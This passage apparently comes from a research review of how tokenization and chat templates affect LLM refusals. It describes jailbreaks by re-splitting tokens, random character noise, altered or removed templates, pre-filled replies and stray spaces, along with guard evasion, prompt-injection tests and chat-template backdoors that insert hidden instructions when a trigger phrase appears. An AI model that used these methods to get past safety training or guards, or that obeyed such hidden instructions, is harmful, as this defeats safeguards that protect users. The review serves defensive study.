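The scatter fits the idea of missing information, since a dedicated glitch circuit would probably produce a shared pattern of activity. But Zhang and colleagues grouped tokens by whether the model answered correctly. Late layers prepare the answer, so their activity would differ between the two groups whatever the cause. The researchers also chose the normal tokens at random, without matching them for length, language or type, so those properties may explain some of the differences. The study did not identify specific heads or neurons that cause the failures.

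Attempts at repair provide better evidence because they change something and measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues moved the MLP activations of glitch tokens closer to the normal range, which repaired 50.06 percent of the tokens in their tests on five models. When Tang and colleagues applied the same method to their ten models, it repaired only 24.63 percent. GlitchEdit, an earlier method, changes only the token's embedding, mixing it with those of similar normal tokens, and it repaired 58.39 percent. For the tokens GlitchEdit repaired, the rest of the network could evidently do the task once it received a better vector.

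GlitchPatch re-splits the text and repairs still more without changing the model. So in most cases the model can already process the string correctly, probably by rebuilding it from familiar fragments in its early layers. The single token bypasses that process and supplies a vector that doesn't represent the whole string as it should. This is good evidence that missing information is the main cause, but it doesn't show that detokenization heads do the repair. Researchers could test that by copying the early-layer vector at the last fragment from a run on the re-split text into a run with the glitch token, then checking whether the model answers correctly.

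The explanation works less well for the "merely confused" fragments. A model that turns "bsite" into "website" has a useful representation of the token but strongly associates it with the complete word. Counting both kinds as glitch tokens makes it harder to find a single mechanism.

### Do glitch tokens make unsafe answers more likely?

To test safety, Tang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and inserted a glitch token into every request. An AI judge, which agreed with human annotators in 93 percent of the cases they checked, classified 23.4 percent of the answers as unsafe. When GlitchPatch re-split the glitch tokens, that share fell to 6.1 percent. It fell from 30.9 to 9.2 percent in Mistral 7B, from 22.1 to 4.9 percent in Qwen3.8 27B, and from 17.3 to 4.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B.

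The text of each request and the model's parameters were the same before and after the repair, so the different token numbers must have caused the difference. The averages probably understate the effect on the repaired tokens, because GlitchPatch has no replacement for about 11 percent of Qwen3.8 27B's glitch tokens. If requests with those tokens remained unsafe at the original rate of 22.1 percent, the rate for the others must have been about 2.8 percent.

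However, the experiment does not show that inserting a glitch token makes a harmful request more likely to succeed, because the researchers did not test the same requests without the inserted token. If the models already gave unsafe answers to 23 percent of those, the glitch token had no effect, and the re-split string made the models more cautious. An odd sequence of fragments might make a request look suspicious. Inserting normal tokens and re-splitting them in the same way would test this.

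Nor is better recognition of the token enough to explain the improvement. The table compares GlitchPatch with three methods that change the model itself. GlitchCleaner, which Fan, Li and Li published in 2026, adds a small trained component that becomes active when a glitch token appears:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired (ten models) | Unsafe answers (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
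| No repair | nothing | none | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | MLP activations | 24.6% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | added component | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | embedding | 58.4% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | token numbers | 85.1% | 6.1% |

GlitchCleaner repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit but leaves almost twice as many unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, which may explain why it leaves fewer. They did not measure any activity related to refusal, so there is no evidence yet that glitch tokens interfere with a particular safety circuit.

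If the effect is real, attackers can exploit it more easily than unusual splits, because the glitch token is part of the canonical tokenization and they only have to type the right string. The developer runs the defence and has access to the token numbers. But an attacker who can submit token numbers could use the same kind of search to find splits that weaken refusal instead of restoring it.

### Are the newest commercial models affected?

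Tang and colleagues found thousands of failing tokens in every model they tested, including several released in 2026, which is strong evidence that the problem persists in recent open models. They also write that it persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the reports they cite for this are much weaker evidence.

For GPT-5, they cite a 2025 essay by Lennart Finke, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. Its title refers to OpenAI's open-weight models, whose vectors researchers can inspect directly, as Miyashita did. GPT-5's weights are not public, so outsiders can only test its behaviour. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report on OpenAI's forum about an endless repetition loop. Models can loop for many reasons, so a loop alone does not show that an undertrained token caused it.

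*Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a different problem, in Claude Opus 5. A user found that a short, ordinary phrase followed by a dash made the model write what looked like somebody else's prompt. When asked why, the model attributed the text to the user. Some readers could not reproduce this, while one saw it in about 70 percent of attempts with a particular wording. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports 649 tests of similar strings of dashes. It also repeats another user's suggestion that the model treats the message it receives as unfinished and continues it.

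Dashes and everyday English words are among the most common tokens in any training set. If the suggested explanation is right, the model misidentifies whose turn it is to speak, which is a failure to follow the chat template rather than a problem with rare tokens.

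## Can splitting the same text differently get past safety training?

Tang and colleagues got safer answers by re-splitting glitch tokens into familiar pieces, but re-splitting ordinary tokens can make answers less safe. Llama 3's tokenizer encodes "penguin" as "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin". In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues re-split harmful requests in this way without changing any letters, and small open models complied more often. This attack requires submitting token numbers directly. But misspellings and random capitals, which anyone can type, have worked against large commercial models, so the weakness is probably broader than tokenization.

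### Why refusal might not carry over

A model learns most of what it knows about language in pretraining, from an enormous body of text, and learns to refuse later, in post-training, from far fewer examples. Both stages normally use only canonical splits. Geh and colleagues argue that pretraining is extensive enough for the model to understand other splits too, whereas post-training suppresses harmful answers mainly when the request is split canonically. If so, some splits should be unusual enough to avoid a refusal but close enough to the canonical one for the model to understand the request.

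To test this, the researchers measure how unusual a split is by counting the tokens it contains that the canonical split doesn't. They call this count its distance from the canonical split. In the toy vocabulary, the canonical split of "hugs" is "hug" + "s". The split "h" + "ug" + "s" introduces two new tokens, so its distance is 2, and "h" + "u" + "g" + "s" has a distance of 3. Longer texts allow greater distances, so they divide each distance by the largest one possible for that text.

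The researchers first measured understanding with 15 multiple-choice questions, which ranged from the capital of France to the lake that borders the most countries. They sampled 128 splits at each distance and gave them to Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, with no sudden drop.

Geh and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a harmful request for malware to attack a financial institution. They sampled 16 splits at each distance, generated 32 answers to each, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for compliance. Answers to the canonical split tended to score lowest. OLMo 2's scores kept rising with distance, while Llama 3's rose and then levelled off or fell. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request, whereas OLMo 2 retains it. Model size may explain the difference,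 since OLMo 2 was by far the largest of the three models. When Zheng and colleagues compared models of similar size, OLMo 2 was the least tolerant of unusual splits.

The two curves fit the hypothesis, but the second comes from a single request. The better evidence is a larger experiment on 665 requests.

### How much more do models comply?

For that experiment, the researchers used a local search, which finds effective splits more efficiently than random sampling. The search needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. They compared it with three attacks that change the text. GCG adds an optimised string after the request. AutoDAN adds text before and after the request, and improves this text with a genetic algorithm. FFA places the request in a fixed scenario, such as a science-fiction story.

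The table gives average scores, on the same scale from 0 to 1, for the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical split) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| Re-splitting | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| Re-splitting and AutoDAN | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

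Re-splitting raised every model's score, but it was the best single attack only on Llama 3. AutoDAN scored almost three times as high as re-splitting on Gemma 2, and FFA scored about twice as high as re-splitting on OLMo 2. Combining re-splitting with AutoDAN gave the highest score on OLMo 2 but did worse on Llama 3 than re-splitting alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks, in which case the text AutoDAN adds would make a refusal more likely.

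The researchers also had GPT-4o mini grade how harmful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.1 to 23.7 percent for Llama 3, from 0.6 to 6.1 percent for Gemma 2 and from 0.3 to 10.8 percent for OLMo 2.

The comparison doesn't include random splits of the same 520 requests, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from unusual splits in general and how much from searching for the most effective ones. All three models are also small, and Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models cope better with unusual splits. A larger model could therefore be more likely to recognise a harmful request, but also more able to answer it.

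### Guards and injected instructions

A guard model that shares a tokenizer with the chat model can receive the same unusual split. Geh and colleagues gave Llama Guard the splits they had found for Llama 3, and gave ShieldGemma the ones they had found for Gemma 2. They didn't search for splits that would get past the guards.

Llama Guard classified 3.3 percent of the AdvBench requests as safe in canonical form and 16.2 percent after re-splitting. In a collection of 45 other requests, it missed 15 before re-splitting and 25 after. ShieldGemma missed 53.3 percent of AdvBench in canonical form and 63.3 percent after re-splitting. The researchers report these rates separately from the jailbreak scores, so the share of requests that both got past the guard and produced a harmful answer is unknown.

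Re-splitting also barely changes how Llama Guard rates harmless questions, unlike the other attacks. Those attacks raised its average estimated probability that a harmless question was unsafe from 0.02 to between 0.38 and 0.95. Llama Guard seems to have learned to recognise the wording of known attacks. Re-splitting adds no wording, and it raised the average only to 0.03.

To test prompt injection, the researchers combined 11 harmless user requests (one is listed twice) with eight versions of an injected instruction and five offensive phrases for the model to print. They generated 64 answers for each of the 440 combinations. Re-splitting the injected instruction consistently raised the success rate.

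The effect is unreliable in the published answers from Llama 3. The user had asked for a correction to a sentence about eating pizza. With the instruction tokenized in the canonical way, the model refused to answer. With the same instruction split differently, it sometimes printed the offensive phrase, sometimes misspelled it, sometimes refused, and sometimes ignored the instruction and corrected the user's sentence.

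### Re-encoding removes the attack

A service that accepts token numbers can stop this attack by decoding every input to text and encoding it again, which restores the canonical split. Geh and colleagues warn that this can lose information, because different tokens sometimes decode to the same string. They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

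These numbers probably overstate the problem. Some tokens contain only part of a character, and each of these becomes the same replacement symbol when decoded alone. 787 such tokens would be enough to form 309,291 pairs. In ordinary text, these tokens appear next to others that complete the character, so decoding the whole sequence loses nothing.

Re-encoding offers no protection when attackers run an open-weight model themselves, since they can skip that step. But they can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so re-splitting the text adds little to what they can already do. The attack matters more as evidence that a safety-trained model's refusals can depend on how a request is split into tokens.

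### Typos and random capitals

An attacker who can only type text can still change its tokens, though more crudely, by altering the characters. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) altered 159 harmful requests with random capitals, scrambled letters and other character noise. They tried up to 10,000 versions of each request, stopping when one worked, and checked by hand every answer that an AI judge had flagged as harmful.

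With up to 10,000 versions of each request, at least one version worked for 89 percent of the requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers asked Claude once, in plain text, it complied with only 0.6 percent. With 100 versions per request, the success rate was 50 percent for GPT-4o and 41 percent for Claude. The whole 100-version test on GPT-4o cost $9.

Repetition alone accounts for part of this success, because a model's answers vary even when the request stays the same. To measure this effect, Hughes and colleagues also sent each plain request 500 times. In the three models they compared, character noise succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repetition. A version that had worked once worked again only about 20 percent of the time, so noise makes a harmful answer more likely, but the model still usually doesn't give one. They attribute the success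 to the variety of the inputs rather than to any particular alteration.

They also found that the success rate *S* after *N* attempts roughly followed a power law,

−log *S* = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. If the law held indefinitely, every request would eventually succeed.

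*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no fixed power law in open models of intermediate size, which it explains by differences in difficulty between requests. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the share of requests that the model still refuses after *N* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> across requests. While many requests of varying difficulty remain, this average can fall slowly, much like a power law. Once only the hardest request remains, it falls exponentially. The shape of the curve at large *N* therefore depends on which requests the researchers included, so extrapolating it far beyond the data is risky.

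In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of noise on newer models. They asked commercial models to continue copyrighted books from their opening words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For the first Harry Potter book, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 altered versions of the instruction, and GPT-4.1 after 5,179. Claude then reproduced 95.8 percent of the book almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

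Ahmed and colleagues ran these tests in August and September 2025. When they checked again in December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, and these results don't show how well character noise works on the newer ones. A model's refusal to reproduce a book may also be easier to get past than its refusal to help with a weapon.

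### A tokenization flaw, or unfamiliar input?

Changing one letter can replace all the tokens in a word, so character noise and re-splitting might exploit the same flaw in tokenization. Or both might work because the model has had too little safety training on unusual input of any kind. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises an earlier account in which some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between being helpful and being safe, and others, as in the second explanation, exploit areas where the model is capable but its safety training did not generalise.

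Attacks that involve no text tokens support the broader explanation, because a flaw in the text tokenizer can't explain why they work. Hughes and colleagues also put harmful requests into images with varying fonts, colours and backgrounds, and into recordings with altered speed, pitch and background noise. With up to 7,200 versions per request, the images succeeded for 56 percent of requests to GPT-4o and the recordings for about 71 percent of requests to its voice version. Altered text was more effective than the images, reaching 87 percent after the same number of attempts, so tokenization may add to the problem.

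*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It left the tokens unchanged and added random noise to their embeddings, trying again until the model complied. This soon broke nearly all the refusals of two small models but took longer to work on a third. Too much noise mostly produced nonsense, much as Llama 3 lost the meaning of requests split very differently from the canonical way.

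The two attacks may also have much the same effect inside a model, since Zheng and colleagues found that models treat unusual splits as typing errors. If so, training a model to refuse misspelled requests should also protect it against re-splitting, and it would be useful to test this.

A modest amount of post-training can teach a model a behaviour, in this case answering fluently, that carries over to splits absent from that training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter base Llama model on instructions and answers, all in canonical form, then gave it questions split into single characters. In its answers, 78.6 percent of the words were on a list of common English words, compared with 7.0 percent when they left out the chat template that separates question from answer. This result counts against Geh and colleagues' explanation that post-training is too small in scale to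 affect other splits.

Refusal may carry over less well than fluency because a model can write fluently whatever the question is, but to refuse, it must recognise that the particular request is harmful. This would explain why an input that is slightly harder to read affects refusal before it affects fluency. The explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and neither study tested it.

Overall, the evidence suggests that re-splitting is one case of a general failure on unfamiliar input. Geh and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that this failure can occur without any change in wording.

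### Is detokenization involved?

If models recognise re-split words by rebuilding them in early layers, harmful requests might succeed because the model rebuilds enough words to understand the request but misses the one that would normally trigger a refusal, or rebuilds it too late.

This is plausible given some results from Yang and colleagues, who studied how models recover words from single characters. Longer tokens were harder to recover. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the recovery score was 86 percent for tokens of two characters but 39 percent for tokens of five or more. Llama 3.2 3B recovered about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. Words recovered late hardly affected its answers. Random splits produced similar patterns.

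But Yang and colleagues tested only ordinary questions, and Geh and colleagues did not examine the models' activations. Neither study links an attack's success to detokenization, so the connection is still a conjecture.

Activation patching could test whether re-split requests get past refusal because the model rebuilds their words poorly. Researchers could run a request in canonical form, copy the early-layer vectors for its words into a run on the re-split request, and check whether the refusal returns. If it did, poorly rebuilt words would be a cause of the failure. If the model still complied, the cause would lie elsewhere. Disabling detokenization would be less informative. The model needs to understand a harmful request to answer it, so disabling the process would probably reduce harmful answers whether or not it normally supports refusal.

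### Training on varied splits

Developers can also use training to make unusual splits familiar to a model. BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, randomly skips merge rules during training, so a model sometimes receives "hug" as "h" and "ug". It was designed to help models handle rare and misspelled words. The number of splits it adds is hard to control. When Steger and colleagues applied it to one sentence with half the merges skipped, it added between 6 and 44 splits.

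StochasTok, a newer method, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones. This gives better control but misses some splits. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore developed a method that samples evenly from all splits at a chosen distance.

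They tested these methods against an adapted version of the search by Geh and colleagues, which looked for splits that made a model answer incorrectly. They used the same small Llama they had tested with random splits, again fine-tuned on questions about letters. After training on canonical splits, it got 94 percent of the questions right when they were split the usual way, but only 6.1 percent when the search chose the splits. After training with the new sampling method, it got 69.6 percent right under the same attack.

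Adding more of the possible splits to the training made the model more robust against stronger searches, but sampling the same set more evenly made no significant difference. The training also brought the model's internal vectors for different splits of a word closer together, especially in deeper layers, while training on canonical splits did not.

How much varied splits harm a model's performance on ordinary text depends on when developers introduce them. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on varied splits raised perplexity on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1 but lowered it on re-split text from 475 to 30. Perplexity on ordinary text rose partly because the model also learned to write unusual splits. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying only the question and keeping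 the answer canonical. In the Llama experiment, accuracy on canonical questions hardly changed.

The researchers also prove a limit on how much re-splitting can change the output of a transformer with one layer:

γ = √2 ‖**W**‖ (*d*/(*d* − 1))<sup>2</sup> *C*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub> √*k*

Here ‖**W**‖ measures the size of the embedding weights, *d* is the length of each embedding, *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> depend on the model's other weights, and *k* is the maximum number of tokens the attacker can change. Quadrupling *k* doubles the limit.

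The theorem supports varied training less strongly than the experiments do. Training can lower the limit only by changing the weights, and the proof doesn't show that training on varied splits changes them in a way that lowers it. The proof also compares the two inputs position by position. That works if an attacker replaces tokens one for one, but splitting "hug" into "h" and "ug" shifts every later token by one position.

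Steger and colleagues tested question answering but not refusal. Their results make it likely that varied splits in safety training would help, but a model could become better at understanding re-split requests without becoming better at refusing them. Fine-tuning a model on re-split examples of refusals, then repeating the attack by Geh and colleagues, would show whether the training helps.

At least one large model, DeepSeek-V3, has already had a limited form of this training. According to Zheng and colleagues, its developers randomly split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks, but did not publish a comparison with a model trained without this step.

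### Models that read bytes

A more radical remedy is to drop the subword vocabulary. Google's ByT5 reads text as individual bytes, so each string has only one possible input sequence and an attacker can't re-split it. The model also has no rare multi-character tokens that its training could have missed. But its sequences are several times longer and take more computation to process. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer reduces that computation by grouping bytes into patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. The grouping depends on the text, so someone who controls the text can still influence it.

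A byte-level model might handle typos more easily, because "the" and "thx" differ by only one byte but have no subword tokens in common. A misspelled request is still unfamiliar when read as bytes, though. Attacks that use noisy images and recordings also succeed, which suggests that refusals can fail without any subword tokens. None of the studies described here measured refusal in a byte-level model, so the safety advantage is still hypothetical.

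Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen's canonical splits of Tamil, Bengali, Armenian and six other languages are already nearly character by character. Such text can hardly be split further, so an attacker has fewer ways to re-split it than English text. Comparing how well refusals withstand typos in these languages and in English would give some indication of how small units affect safety, although Qwen has probably also had much less safety training in these languages.

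## Why does refusal depend on the chat template?

Typos and unusual splits weaken refusal by changing the request, but changing the control tokens around an ordinary request can also weaken refusal. The tokens that close the user's message and open the reply (13 and 12 in the toy vocabulary) are the same for every request, but attention heads can store information about the request at their positions. Leong, Yin and colleagues (*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, 2025) argue that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the information stored there. Their experiments support this for six small open models but don't fully explain why changing the template makes models less safe.

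### Attention moves to the template

Llama 3's template puts five tokens between the request and the reply: a marker that ends the user's message, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the line break. Attention heads can't use later positions, so template tokens before the request can't hold information about it. Leong and colleagues therefore studied only the template tokens after the request.

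They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens. The models were Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. For each attention head, they calculated

δ<sub>*R*</sub> = α<sub>*R*</sub>(harmful) − α<sub>*R*</sub>(harmless)

where α<sub>*R*</sub> is the average share of attention that the last template token gives to region *R*, either the request or the template. A positive value means that the region gets more attention when the request is harmful.

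In all six models, the attention of some heads shifted strongly towards the template. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to "tea" when the request was about types of green tea, but to "assistant" when it was about evading plagiarism detection.

Llama 2 is a partial exception. In Llama 3 8B, the request lost 0.050 of the average head's attention and the template gained 0.045. In Llama 2, the request lost 0.178, but the template gained only 0.025. Most of the rest went to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink, which suggests that many heads became inactive instead of attending to the template.

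### Patching the template

Leong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the models use what they store in the template. They took the information that attention heads read from a harmless request and copied it into a run on a harmful one, either at the request's tokens or at the template's. A probe on the model's final activations measured how close the model came to complying. The probe classified requests as harmful or harmless with 98.7 percent accuracy.

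Patching the template in a few important heads moved the models far towards compliance. Patching the request had much less effect in most models, even across many more heads.

The models still use the request. The template tokens contain information about it only because earlier layers moved the information there. When the researchers patched the request, they left the information stored at the template tokens unchanged, so the model could still use it to detect that the request was harmful.

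The probe measures refusal only indirectly, so the researchers also had the models write full answers while they replaced the template information in a chosen share of heads. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, or more often. This replacement was especially effective on the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted the other attacks best.

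The template may store a general summary of the request rather than only a judgement about harm, much as a full stop can store information about the sentence before it. The evidence is one reply to a harmful request, which Llama 3 8B began with "A simple math problem!" before complying. That opening probably came from the harmless request that supplied the patch. Repeating the experiment with a decision unrelated to safety, such as which language to answer in, would show whether refusal depends on the template more than other behaviour does.

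### Attention heads or MLPs?

Other studies disagree about which components matter most for refusal. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* reports that disabling a single attention head made Llama 2 7B Chat answer 16 times as many harmful requests. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead points to the MLPs. In two pairs of models, copying weights from the safety-trained model into its unaligned counterpart transferred refusal mainly through the MLP weights from the middle layers.

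These findings are compatible if the original model already has heads that carry information about the request to later positions, and safety training mainly changes how the MLPs respond to that information. No study has tested this explanation. Copying additional safety-trained MLPs sometimes reduced refusal, so the components also interact in ways that nobody has traced. There is good evidence that the template positions are part of the mechanism, but researchers have not yet described a complete refusal circuit.

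### What jailbreaks do to the stored information

Leong and colleagues then examined two jailbreaks in Llama 3 8B. AmpleGCG adds a generated string to the request, and PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite the request. Both change only the user's message. The researchers measured how often a probe classified the activations as harmful at each layer and template position.

Successful attacks lowered this rate at all five template positions. In failed attacks, the rate also started low at the last few positions, but it rose sharply in the middle layers to about the level of an undisguised harmful request. In a separate experiment, patching single template positions also affected refusal most in the middle layers.

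The difference between successful and failed attacks is only correlational evidence that the model makes its refusal decision at the template. A well-disguised request would look less harmful there even if the model made that decision elsewhere.

The researchers next tried to make refusal less dependent on the template. They found that a probe trained at one template position could also recognise harmful content in the first 50 tokens of the model's answer. While the model wrote, they checked each activation **x** against the probe's direction **d** and changed it as follows:

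**x** ← **x** + α**d** if **x**·**d** > λ

Here λ is the threshold for harmful content and α sets the strength of the change. Activations below the threshold stay the same. Adding **d** strengthens the signal that the content is harmful, which can trigger a refusal after the answer has begun. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt:

| Model | Attack | Without the change | With the change |
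|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

A signal found at the template can thus still produce refusals later in the conversation. But strengthening that signal might stop an attack regardless of why the attack worked, so the result doesn't prove that the attacks succeeded by disturbing the template. Researchers could test this by copying the template activations from the undisguised request into the jailbreak run and checking whether the model refuses again.

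Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept because it leaves the model's learned dependence on the template in place. They also chose the probe using answers produced by PAIR and AmpleGCG, two of the three attacks in the table, and did not report how often it interrupts harmless answers.

### Removing or replacing the template

An earlier study changed the template itself. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent the 520 AdvBench requests to eight models. They removed all the control tokens, replaced the template with another model's, or began the assistant's reply with a short phrase of agreement for the model to continue. The table gives the share of answers that the guard Llama Guard 2 judged harmful. A dash means that the model already uses that template or that its service did not allow the change:

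| Model | Normal | No control tokens | OpenAI's template | Vicuna's template | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | – | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | – | 77.7% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | – | – | 83.5% |
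| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | – | – | – | 24.2% |

Every model became less safe under at least one change. The wording of the opening phrase also mattered. When the researchers tailored it to each request, the rate rose to 83.1 percent for Claude 2.1 but fell to 11.0 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

Removing the template reduced the safety of the Llama models much more than replacing it did, and Mistral became safer with either replacement. Refusal in these models therefore doesn't depend on the exact control tokens used in training. This fits the theory of Leong and colleagues, because a different template still provides positions between the request and the reply where information can collect. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are exceptions, since replacing the template reduced their safety about as much as removing it.

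Removing the template may also disrupt chat behaviour in general. Zheng and colleagues found that a small Llama model's fluency on unusual splits depended heavily on the template. Without the template, 90.6 percent of Vicuna's answers contained no standard refusal phrase, but the guard classified only 40.4 percent as harmful. Many of the others may have been irrelevant or incoherent.

An attacker can also get around the template by starting the model's reply for it. If the end of the template is where a model first computes whether to refuse, an opening phrase placed after the template puts the model past that point, and it only has to continue the answer. This explanation is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not examine the models' activations.

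Template changes also make other jailbreaks more effective. GPTFuzzer, which automatically generates variations of jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 7.3 percent of requests to Llama 2 with the normal template and 83.3 percent without control tokens.

### Training against altered templates

Jiang and colleagues tested defences on Vicuna, the most vulnerable of the four open models on average. Adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks, was the most effective. After 20 passes through these examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 40.4 percent to zero without control tokens, from 89.4 to 1.9 percent with the fixed opening phrase, and from 88.5 to 6.4 percent with tailored phrases.

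The training also lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, from 6.28 to 6.02. The drop is only about 4 percent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it significant because, by their comparison, it took Vicuna from around the level of Llama 2 70B Chat to below Llama 2 7B Chat. Training for five passes lowered the score less, to 6.15, but left a third of the answers harmful under OpenAI's template.

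The alternatives were worse. A system message reminding Vicuna to be responsible lowered the score to 6.07, and 63.3 percent of answers with the fixed opening phrase were still harmful. SafeDecoding, which makes unsafe continuations less likely as the model writes, lowered the score to 5.93 and did not reduce the success of the opening-phrase attack.

The researchers tested adversarial training on new examples of the same attacks, so the results don't show whether it would protect against template changes that weren't in the training.

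### One extra space

A single added character can affect whether a model refuses. Lin, Brown and colleagues accidentally added a space to the end of Vicuna's template, just before the reply, while working on another experiment. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), they tested this change on eight models with 100 AdvBench requests.

The share of answers without a refusal rose from 3 to 100 percent in Vicuna 7B, from 36 to 100 percent in Guanaco 7B, from 8 to 62 percent in ChatGLM 6B and from 21 to 58 percent in Mistral 7B. It changed less in Falcon and MPT, by 11 and 6 percentage points. In Llama 3 it rose only from 0 to 3 percent, and Llama 2 always refused. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, and this classification was correct for 74 of the 80 answers they checked manually.

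The tokenizer normally merges a space into the next word's token, so a lone space token is rare. When Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. They suggest that the added space leads the model to start a numbered list, and that starting with a number steers it into answering instead of refusing.

Changes in the models' predictions support this. None of the models began its reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space. Llama 2 and Llama 3, which continued to refuse, did not. Llama 2 normally starts every reply with a space, so its training had probably made the extra token familiar.

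To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, but added a space to the start of each example for one copy. The attack then succeeded on 99 percent of requests to the ordinary copy and 23 percent of requests to the copy trained with the added spaces. This is good evidence that training a model on the token protects it.

But numbered lists can't explain every failure. The copy trained with spaces was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks, and nearly any added token made Falcon stop refusing. Some of these characters mostly produced nonsense. An extra token also moves the position where the model begins its reply, which might disrupt how it processes the template. Lin and colleagues did not test this possibility, and Leong and colleagues did not study tokens added after the template.

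Unlike a glitch token, the lone space appears in the model's training data, but only in a narrow range of contexts. The problem can also arise without an attacker, since a developer can easily leave a stray space at the end of a template.

### Who can change a template?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its template freely. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search to find effective changes and reports an average success rate of 98.2 percent on twelve open models. But like re-splitting, changing the template adds little to what people who control the model can already do.

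Somebody who distributes a model file can instead attack the people who download it. Many open models circulate in GGUF, a file format that packages the weights with a chat template, which is a small program that can include conditions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contains a chosen trigger phrase, the modified template inserts a hidden instruction where system messages normally go. Otherwise, it works normally.

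The researchers tested 18 models. The trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90 to 15 percent on average, and in another test it made models include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80 percent of the time. They measured no loss of performance without the trigger. The weights are unchanged, so checking them does not reveal the attack. The automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not detect the altered files either.

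This backdoor works because the model obeys an instruction that appears to come from the system, so the attacker doesn't need to weaken refusal. A filter that checks only the user's message can't catch the instruction, because the template adds it separately. Comparing the template with the original developer's version before using the file would reveal the change. Many people may need to make this check, since Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, and third parties often repackage and redistribute models.

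Users of a hosted service normally control only the text of their messages, which the service inserts into its own template. They can't remove the template, but text in a message may imitate its markers. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks based on control tokens can work on hosted services, particularly those that run open-weight models with public templates.

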